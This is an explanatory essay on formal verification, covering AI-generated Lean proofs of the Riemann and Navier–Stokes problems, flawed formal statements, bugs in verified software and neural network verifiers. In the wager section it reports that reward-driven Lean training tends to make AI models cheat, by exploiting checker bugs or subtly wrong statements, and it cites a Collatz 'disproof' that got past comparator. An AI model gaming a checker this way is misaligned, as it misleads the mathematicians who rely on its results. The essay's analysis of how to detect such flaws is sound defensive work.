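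The final explanation of a proof may be much shorter than its code. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes this case and points out that people can only shorten a proof once they understand it.

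The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A machine check alone meets none of these conditions, though it should make acceptance easier. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to IBTimes Australia, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, later told BBC News that it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize and that its rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

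Another claimed proof appeared at the same time as the first, which mathematicians could trust but not yet explain. Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, says he spent twelve years on a proof of the generalised version without any AI. His proof is written for human readers but has no Lean version, so Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* said it was too early to say whether it holds.

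### A wager on a flawed proof

In 2026 two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. To decide the bet in favour of the pessimist, the proof has to meet several conditions:

- It claims a significant result and passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum.
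- It is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a bug or vulnerability in Lean.
- At least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers the flaw.

The pessimist has researched formal methods for about eight years and works in computer security. He expects AI companies to train their models heavily on Lean proofs, because the checker supplies an automatic reward, and he argues that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. The optimist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this. He expects people to find more soundness bugs and some AI system to exploit one. They disagree about whether experts would need more than two days to notice the exploit.

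The optimist's main argument is that investigators get an inert copy of everything the attacker submitted and can examine it in many ways. For example, a program could write every declaration in a file back out as ordinary source code and check which ones Lean's elaborator rejects. This test exposes the Collatz "disproof". An exploit would have to pass every such test, including ones investigators invent after seeing the proof.

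Automated tests matter because new proofs can be very large. The optimist thinks people would easily find an exploit in a small file, but he worries that they could miss a small exploit in an enormous file. Alpöge's proof shows that legitimate submissions can now be that large, so size alone is no longer a reason for suspicion.

The Collatz "disproof" came close to meeting the conditions. It exploited a bug that got past even comparator, and three days passed between its publication and the bug report. But even the pessimist says that anyone who reviewed the file could have discovered the cheat.

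Sutherland's confidence and the pessimist's bet are compatible. Sutherland was judging one proof, which several current checkers had accepted and whose target was a well-known definition. The bet is about whether at least one flawed proof succeeds in a whole year. If fifty AI-generated proofs of notable results appeared that year, each with a 1% chance of being flawed and surviving for 48 hours, the chance of at least one such proof would be about 40%.

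A wrong statement seems more likely to lead to such a case than a kernel exploit. An exploit has to get past the official kernel and, in a careful check, several other programs, and developers are actively repairing all of them. Only human readers can catch a wrong statement, because comparator accepts whatever target its user supplies. The optimist admits that he gave this possibility little attention. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the target was one short definition that experts had already reviewed. A result in a newer field may need dozens of definitions that Mathlib lacks, and if the AI system that wrote the proof also wrote those definitions, comparing the proof with them is not an independent check.

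## Does a checked theorem say what people take it to say?

A mistake in the target statement can make a theorem true for reasons that have nothing to do with its subject. For example, it is a theorem that every even prime number greater than 2 ends in the digit 7, because no even prime is greater than 2, so there is no counterexample. Logicians call this theorem vacuous because its hypotheses contradict one another. The same proof would also show that no even prime greater than 2 ends in 7.

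The contradiction is harder to see when the hypotheses are in separate files. One file might require a speed of at most 10, meaning metres per second, and another a speed of at least 20, meaning kilometres per hour. Formally, both are conditions on the same number, and no number meets both, so any theorem that assumes both is vacuous.

A specification can also be too weak. Suppose someone specifies only that a sorting routine's output must be in order and contain every element of the input. Given 3, 1, 2, a correct routine returns 1, 2, 3, but 1, 2, 3, 99 also meets both conditions. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 upwards, a routine could meet them by returning every number from 0 to the largest input. It could also reduce two 5s to one, which would be a serious error in a list of payments. The usual fix is to require each value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.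 Even then, the specification doesn't limit how long the routine may take.

### When the screen misleads

Even when a formal statement is correct, people read it as displayed text, so Pollack counted display software as part of the trusted computing base. In *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012), Freek Wiedijk calls a proof assistant Pollack-inconsistent, roughly, if it can display a proved theorem as text that the same assistant would parse as a false statement.

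A kernel can store a theorem correctly while the display software shows it incorrectly. Many kernels don't rely on names to tell variables apart, and the display software chooses the names. If it chose x for both variables in the theorem "for every number x there is a number y such that x < y", the screen would show "for every number x there is a number x such that x < x", which is false.

Wiedijk found examples in several widely used proof assistants. He proposed that after printing a formula, the assistant should read its own text back, compare the result with the original, and print the formula again in more detail if the two differ. This catches the confusion between x and y, but not every misleading display. If a file makes the symbol "0" stand for the number 1, both on input and on the screen, the true statement 1 + 1 = 2 appears as "0 + 0 = 2". The assistant reads this text back correctly,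 so the check passes even though a person would be misled. Typing the target in a fresh file, without the author's notation, avoids this problem.

### A formal problem that anyone could settle

One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks, roughly, whether a fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed. In January 2026, in a discussion that Freeman (2026) started, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Lean users examined a public formal statement of this problem from a collection called LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems. The statement had two branches: either every version of the problem has a solution that stays smooth for ever, or some version breaks down.

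Tomas Skrivan noticed that neither branch of the statement could be true. The first required a solution's duration to equal infinity, but the duration was an ordinary real number. The second required a solution that no other solution outlasts. But a solution could be given any region of space, including an empty one, where every equation holds vacuously, so a longer-lasting "solution" always exists. The region had a default value, and whoever wrote the statement had apparently mistaken it for a requirement.

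Mirek Olšák proved both points in about twenty lines of Lean. His proofs depended only on the mistakes in the statement and had nothing to do with fluids.

Five days earlier, Rute had called for challenge files for many open problems. He named this collection as one of two that came close, though he had reservations and warned that a target could itself be wrong. In the January discussion, he said he wasn't worried about famous problems, because the community would quickly scrutinise any claimed solution. He worried more about minor theorems that don't get that attention.

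### OpenAI's theorem and the question people meant

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution that about 10,000 cooperating AI agents had found. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. The proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, and nobody seems to have found an error in it, but people disagree about which question it answers.

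Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem in 2000. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

- A: without an outside force, every suitable smooth starting flow in unbounded space stays smooth for ever.
- B: the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: in unbounded space, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force allow no flow that stays smooth for ever with bounded energy.
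- D: the periodic version of C.

Statements A and C could both be true, because C permits an outside force and A doesn't. A proof of C therefore leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. OpenAI proved that for every positive ν there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region of space and time, that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed as t approaches 1. The fluid's energy stays bounded throughout. No other smooth flow with bounded energy can avoid the breakdown, because with the same start and the same force it would have to coincide with this one until then.

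It is easy to produce a force for a flow that blows up by choosing the flow, putting it into the first equation and calling whatever is left over f. Normally f also becomes infinite, which the official problem forbids. OpenAI's agents found a narrowing, stretching vortex in which the enormous terms cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which describes the company's Lean code, gives the formal theorems as C and D for every positive viscosity. Both statements allow an outside force, but most specialists had been working on the unforced problem. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who accepts that OpenAI settled the prize question but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba replies that every known fluid is under some outside force, so including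 one makes sense. His argument holds for gravity, but OpenAI's force is contrived, and nobody expects to meet it in nature.

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, examined whether a construction like OpenAI's could work without such a force. They focused on two of its features. Near the blow-up, the flow averaged around its axis obeys particular limits on its size and on how sharply it varies in each direction, and the flow is exactly symmetric about the axis in a shrinking core. They proved that a flow with both features cannot blow up if the force is analytic in space and stays bounded, along with its first and second derivatives. A function is analytic if it equals its power series near every point, so its values in any small region determine the rest. The result covers flows with no force, since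 a force of zero meets these conditions.

The proof first shows that if the force is analytic, the velocity at any moment before the blow-up is analytic too, so the flow's symmetry in the core must extend throughout the surrounding region. A second theorem then shows that a symmetric flow within those limits stays smooth. The proof does not apply to OpenAI's force, because that force is zero on one side of a sharp boundary but not on the other, which is impossible for an analytic function.

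The theorem rules out unforced constructions with both features, but not one whose core is slightly asymmetric or whose speed grows in a different pattern. Howlett reports it as showing something broader, that OpenAI's method can never solve the unforced problem without some completely new idea. Constantin and colleagues state that they have not verified OpenAI's proof.

Howlett calls the force a loophole, which is a little unfair, because Fefferman included it in the official description, and Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years studying breakdown under a force. OpenAI's theorem answers the question as Fefferman wrote it. But a reader who knows the Navier–Stokes problem only as the question of whether fluids can break down without an external force will take the headline to mean something nobody has proved. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't prevent this misunderstanding, because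 the formal theorem is exactly what was intended.

### Testing a statement

Authors can test a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. They can rule out a vacuous theorem by giving one example that meets all its hypotheses. Trying to find such an example for the theorem about even primes would have failed at once. They can also look for an easy proof of the statement or of its negation, which is how Olšák exposed the broken collection. For a program, they can deliberately introduce a bug and see whether the verification still succeeds. If a sorting routine passes after someone makes it append 99, the specification is too weak.

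Another way to test definitions is to prove small theorems about them. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a Lean version of Fefferman's four statements, includes several about divergence, the rate at which fluid flows out of a point. They show that the divergence of a constant flow is zero and that the divergence of a sum of two smooth flows is the sum of their divergences. These theorems are only weak evidence that the definition is right, because a faulty definition that always returned zero would pass all of them. A better test is a case with a known nonzero answer, such as a flow whose velocity at every point equals the point's position, where the divergence should be 3.

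The same file documents a pitfall in how Lean handles derivatives. Lean has to return a value even where a function has no derivative, just as it has to give the zeta function some value at 1. By convention it returns zero, which is known as a junk value. A flow too jagged to have derivatives would therefore count as having zero divergence, and so as incompressible. Google DeepMind's definition of a solution prevents this by separately requiring the velocity to be smooth.

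Comparing two definitions is often more informative than testing one. For example, one author may define a prime as a number with exactly two divisors, and another as a number p greater than 1 that divides a or b whenever it divides a × b. A proof that the two definitions agree for every whole number makes a mistake in either unlikely, unless both authors made the same one. Equivalences between theorems need more care, because any two proved statements trivially imply each other, whatever they mean. Such an equivalence is evidence about meaning only if its proof doesn't rely on either statement being true.

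A definition that someone else wrote before the proof existed also protects against an author adjusting the target to fit the proof, as it did for the Riemann Hypothesis. Google DeepMind's version of the Navier–Stokes problem was public by May 2026, four months before OpenAI's announcement. Deriving statement C of DeepMind's version from OpenAI's Lean theorem would be a useful check. On paper, its conditions on the data are easy to meet, because OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and the force on it is zero outside a bounded region.

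Even an official description can contain a mistake. Fefferman's text for periodic flows originally did not require the pressure to be periodic, and the Clay Mathematics Institute later added this in an erratum. Without this requirement, a fluid at rest could start moving by itself. Let every point of the fluid have the same velocity a(t), with a(0) = 0, and let the pressure be −a′(t)·x. Both equations then hold with no outside force, however a(t) changes. The velocity is periodic because it is the same everywhere, but the pressure is not, because it grows steadily in one direction. Requiring periodic pressure forces a′(t) to be zero, so a fluid at rest stays at rest.

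### What program proofs have covered

For software, a correct specification isn't enough, because the verified part of a program depends on code and hardware outside the proof. An example is lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data shorter than one gigabyte returns exactly the original data. By itself this is a weak specification, because a "compressor" and a "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor didn't produce, such as files made by an attacker. Other proofs cover more of the compression code, including its checksums.

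Gopinathan describes his test of the program in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the test would not know there were proofs about the code and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. After 105.8 million runs over about 19 hours, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

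The first was the overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. The processor's whole numbers wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets a program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that lists its contents as this size can trigger the error.

The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, the code that reads the headers of a ZIP file. None of the program's theorems cover this parser. If a small file's header lists a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the parser tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. An attacker could use such files to shut down a service, which is called a denial-of-service attack. The standard unzip program avoids the crash by comparing the size in the header with the actual size of the file.

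The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proofs leave out. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they assume that the following work correctly:

- about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the system
- the hardware, including the caches that hold copies of recently used data
- any device that can write to memory without going through the processor

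On supported processors, the developers don't have to trust the compiler, because automatic tools verify its output. The treatment of virtual memory depends partly on human judgement, because the developers had to choose which conditions to prove and the proof assistant could not detect a missing one. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know this assumption is false. For example, a program can reveal a secret through how long it takes to run, and the model does not include timing. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

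seL4 advises anyone who doubts the proof to worry about these assumptions before worrying about Isabelle, which checked most of it. Studies of other verified software support this advice. The largest test of compilers was Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Xuejun Yang and colleagues described it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for disagreements. This uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

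In CompCert, the verified compiler, Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in the front end, which its proof did not then cover, but none in the verified optimisation stages. They also found that the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of numbers inside instructions, so CompCert could output an instruction that the processor does not have. The developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such instructions, and it did. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found no wrong-code errors in the version of CompCert under development in early 2011.

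In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that each run on several computers coordinating over a network. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layers that connect the verified code to the operating system and the network. In Chapar, for example, a network packet that arrived twice could make the data inconsistent. Three bugs were in specifications, including one for IronFleet that allowed the system to carry out a client's request more than once. The other two were in tools that ran the verification.

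The failures can be sorted by where they occurred. "Environment" here means whatever a program runs on or communicates with, including assumptions about it.

| Software | Failure | Place |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Crash on a false file size | Unverified code |
| lean-zip | Overflow in Lean's runtime | Environment |
| CompCert | Wrong code from the front end | Unverified code |
| CompCert | Missing limit in the processor model | Environment |
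| Distributed systems | 11 bugs in connecting layers | Unverified code, often with a wrong assumption about the environment |
| Distributed systems | 3 bugs | Specification |
| Distributed systems | 2 bugs | Verification tools |

The boundaries between these places are not sharp. Gopinathan calls the parser's crash a missing specification, because nobody had stated what the parser should do with a false size. Sorting the bugs by place is still useful because each place needs a different remedy. Tests can find mistakes in unverified code, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool, aimed mostly at the connecting layers, that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It is harder to find a weak specification by running the program, because the program may behave well even if the proof doesn't require it to.

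### Can a proof be about a physical machine?

Long before any of these projects, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification could not deliver what its supporters hoped. They made several objections besides the one about blind faith. Mathematicians read a proof because they want to use its theorem or its ideas, but nobody wants to read thousands of lines proving that one payroll program is correct. The specification of a real program can be as long and untidy as the program itself, and it changes as often. And because requirements are informal while a specification is formal, the step from one to the other must be informal.

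The last objection still stands, as the broken Navier–Stokes statement illustrates, but the others are somewhat weaker now. People don't need to read a program's proof if they can run a checker, and projects such as seL4 and CompCert have kept proofs of large programs up to date for many years. People can also still explain a proof to one another after a machine has checked it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript but found it very hard to learn from. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) soon gave a readable account of how to construct the vortex, including a new simplified model of its core. *Part II* (2026) explains how oscillating pulses cancel the part of the force that would not be smooth. Lei and Ren claim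 no original mathematical contribution. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought machine proofs would never be retold in this way, though most program proofs will never attract such interest.

James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that the word "program" can mean either an abstract algorithm or something that causes a physical machine to behave in a certain way. People can prove theorems about the algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but only observation can show what a program causes a machine to do. On his view, a proof that a program adds two numbers correctly therefore cannot guarantee that a particular chip will do so tomorrow.

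Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal, *Communications of the ACM*, calling the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. Defenders of verification answered that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical hardware. Engineers prove theorems about a model of a bridge and test separately whether the model fits the bridge, and programmers can do the same.

Fetzer was right about the logic, and seL4's developers accept his point, writing that a cosmic ray can change memory whatever anyone has proved. But his argument applies equally to a proof that removes almost every fault and to one that removes none. How much verification helps in practice is an empirical question, and Csmith provides unusually good evidence because it ran the same kind of test on verified and unverified compilers. It found many bugs in the optimisation stages of the other compilers and none in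 CompCert's. The evidence from lean-zip is weaker because nobody ran an unverified version through the same 105.8 million tests, and because fuzzing is much better at finding crashes than incorrect output.

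## How are neural networks verified, and who checks the verifier?

A trained neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic, so people can prove theorems about it. They rarely have a specification of its whole task. For example, nobody can formally define which photographs show a pedestrian, so they prove narrower properties instead. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P, a neural network verifier tries to prove that P(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

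A common property is robustness, where X contains every input within a small distance of a given example, such as a photograph, and P requires the network to give all of them nearly the same output. Other properties come from knowledge of the task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites one for the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". Testing cannot establish such properties, because X contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

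Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input x in X for which P(f(x)) is false. If a verifier finds one, anyone can run the network on it and confirm the failure. If it reports that none exists, the user needs either a certificate or a reason to trust the program, just as when a SAT solver returns "unsatisfiable".

### Bounds for a small network

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which each lie between −1 and 1:

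h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is active when its input is positive and returns that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Practical networks have many layers of units. Each unit multiplies values from the layer before by weights, adds up the results, and applies a ReLU or another simple function to the sum. The weights are most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

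Suppose the property is y ≤ 3. The simplest method computes a range for each quantity in turn. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4, which doesn't prove the property. The range for y is too wide because the method treats h1 and h2 as unrelated, although h1 can reach 2 only if x2 is 1 and h2 can reach 2 only if x2 is −1.

A better method keeps a linear formula for each unit as well as a range. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, explain it with DeepPoly, a widely used example. If a unit's input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

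ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is a straight line that rises from 0 at b = l to u at b = u, and ReLU(b) never exceeds it in between. In the small network, l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is b/2 + 1. This gives h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The formulas work where the ranges failed because x2 cancels out. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such formulas backwards, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the inputs.

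The linear bound only just proves the property. It could not prove y ≤ 2.5, which is also true. A method that can fail on a true property is called incomplete. A complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

### Splitting into cases

Complete methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear once the verifier has decided which units are active. The small network has four cases:

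| h1 | h2 | y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

So y is at most 2, and the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 reaches this value.

Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, or up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, so verifiers split a unit into its two cases only when they have to. They don't need to split a unit if the bounds show that it is always active or always inactive. They can also stop exploring a branch once the bounds prove the property there. These shortcuts can rule out an enormous number of cases, but they don't always suffice. The verification problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case it is about as hard as SAT.

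In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows mismatches between a unit's input and output, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only if the repairs keep failing. Its successor is Marabou. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic search. The verifier first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLUs. If there is no solution, there is no counterexample. If the solution satisfies every ReLU, it is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits one unit into its two cases and repeats the process for each.

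The verifier α,β-CROWN, from Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois, combines splitting into cases with linear bounds, which graphics processors can compute for many cases at once. The α is the slope of a lower bound on ReLU. ReLU(b) is at least α·b for any α between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts these slopes to get the tightest result. The β refers to weights that bring the conditions of each case, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, into the bound.

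### How large a network can be

The best evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

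The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 tasks for this network range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. The main track had 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each, and α,β-CROWN lost only 56 points overall, so it must have solved some of these tasks. We can't tell from its total score how many of those solutions were proofs.

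Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some networks with 67 million parameters have only two inputs, so the verifier has a much smaller input space to search. The competition's vision transformers have under 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers, because their designers had to shrink them to make verification feasible. Transformers multiply computed quantities together, and those products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

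Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured how often verification fails on image classifiers trained to be provably robust. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. The worst network classified 85% of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove only 60% both correct and robust when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and it reached no answer for another 14%.

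Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool, which tries a standard attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. The extra techniques in the best verifiers therefore mostly help produce proofs, which users cannot easily check.

### Wrong answers

Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect results for the tool Agate, 94 for fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These figures include missing counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's author says a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples his tool printed. Five tools have no recorded errors. One is Vibecheck, which finished a close second. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

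A clean record in the competition is limited evidence that a tool is reliable, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every tool that reported a proof gets 10 points. A tool loses 150 points if its "proof" is refuted, so claiming a proof without having one gains points on average whenever the chance of refutation is below one in sixteen.

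SobolBox samples inputs and uses optimisation to search for the most extreme outputs. It reports that a property holds if it finds no output that violates it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

The choice of benchmark tasks can also hide soundness bugs. The vision transformer benchmark excludes most of the images for which an attack had found a counterexample, so a verifier that always answered "holds" might do very well on the rest. An image benchmark called CIFAR100 includes some tasks with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch such verifiers.

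A verifier can still pass that test if it runs an ordinary attack before it attempts a proof, since the attack will find the easy counterexamples. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues therefore hid counterexamples in networks by training each one to misclassify a chosen point in the input region but correctly classify the points that ordinary attacks reach. Any verifier that "proves" such a network robust in that region has a soundness bug, and they found such bugs in established verifiers. VNN-COMP now includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 60 tasks inspired by this work.

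Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built another benchmark with known answers by turning SAT problems into networks. For example, if x and y are 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(y − x) outputs 1 when the clause "x or ¬y" is false and 0 when it is true. The network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. It can do this with x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. Half of the 100 formulas are satisfiable, and a verifier is wrong if it reports that no counterexample exists for a network built from a satisfiable formula. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future scoring.

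Some disagreements between verifiers come from how the problem is specified. VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no formal grammar until version 2.0 this year, so each tool interpreted it with its own parser. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the documentation for ONNX, the format used for the networks, describes the convolution operator in one sentence without a mathematical definition. Two verifiers could therefore both reason correctly but prove theorems about different functions. The specifications are also hard to read. A robustness property that takes one line in mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines in the older version of VNN-LIB, because it lists the limits for every pixel separately. Whoever writes the specification also has to negate the property by hand.

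### Certificates for each case

One could audit a verifier's code, but mature verifiers are large programs that change constantly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) cites the view that proving one correct directly would be close to infeasible. The alternative is to have the verifier output a certificate with each answer.

Once the verifier has fixed each ReLU in a network as active or inactive, it only has to show that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If there is no solution, Farkas's lemma guarantees that the inequalities can be multiplied by suitable non-negative numbers and added up to give a contradiction. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) writes the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, and defines a Farkas certificate as a list λ of non-negative numbers for which λᵀA = 0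 and λᵀb < 0. If some v satisfied all the inequalities, multiplying by λ would give 0 ≤ λᵀb, which contradicts λᵀb < 0.

In the small network, a counterexample to y ≤ 3 would have y above 3. Linear solvers work with "at least" rather than "more than", so the verifier tries to rule out y ≥ 3, which proves slightly more than necessary. The linear bound from before allows y = 3 and so doesn't settle this. Take the case in which both units are active. The network's equations then give y = 2·x1, and the relevant inequalities are:

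1. y − 2·x1 ≤ 0
2. x1 ≤ 1
3. −y ≤ −3

The certificate is (1, 2, 1). Adding the first inequality, twice the second, and the third cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1. The inequalities require y to be at least 3 and at most 2, which is impossible. Finding the multipliers may take a long search in a large network, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

A proof for the whole network is a tree of case splits with a certificate at the end of each branch:

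```
Is y ≥ 3 possible?
├─ h1 inactive: y = h2 and h2 ≤ 2, so 3 ≤ 2
└─ h1 active
   ├─ h2 inactive: y = x1 + x2, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, so 3 ≤ 2
   └─ h2 active: y = 2·x1 and x1 ≤ 1, so 3 ≤ 2
```

The tree needs only three branches, because the first contradiction holds whether or not h2 is active. That contradiction uses the bound h2 ≤ 2, which does not follow from linear arithmetic alone, so the proof has to record it as a lemma. The bound holds because the input to h2, x1 − x2, is at most 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2.

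To check such a tree, a program does the following:

- It compares the equations and bounds at the top of the tree with the original question.
- At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both cases of a ReLU in the network.
- It confirms that each lemma follows from one of a fixed list of rules.
- At the end of each branch, it multiplies and adds the inequalities and confirms the contradiction.

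If the program skipped the second check, a proof could simply leave out the branch that contains a counterexample.

### Marabou's proofs

In 2022, Isac and colleagues added proof production to the neural network verifier Marabou, and they knew of no earlier one that produced proofs. The main difficulty was that a run can tighten the bounds on its variables many thousands of times, and most of these steps play no part in the final contradiction, so storing a justification for every step would waste memory. Marabou instead keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and replaces a list when the corresponding bound improves. The lists refer to the bounds given at the start or added by a split or a lemma, so the checker doesn't need the intermediate steps.

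Isac and colleagues tested Marabou and a proof checker on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that there was no counterexample for 113 of them. The proofs for these had more than 1.46 million branch ends, each with its own certificate. The checker rejected 77 certificates, or about one in 19,000, probably because of rounding errors, and these affected 16 of the 113 proofs. The researchers then gave the 77 cases to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, and it confirmed that each was contradictory in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore correct despite the errors in its proofs, and a slow but exact solver could repair those proofs because each remaining piece was small.

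Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than the original search. The 5.7% figure seems to understate the slowdown, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and users who need a proof lose whatever speed those parts provide. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reported that proof production still worked with only some of the program's features.

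The 2022 proofs also don't cover the step in which Marabou simplifies the question before the search. If that step wrongly removed h2 as never active, the proof could be valid but apply to a different network.

### Checkers and rules with their own proofs

The 2022 checker was an ordinary C++ program, so its users had to trust its code and its rounded arithmetic. Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a commercial system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes how it reads Marabou's proof trees. The new checker is proved correct, meaning that any tree it accepts rules out a counterexample. It uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't make it accept a false contradiction. According to Komendantskaya, it was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.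 Its users still have to trust Imandra, and it can't handle larger networks than Marabou can, because it needs Marabou's proof.

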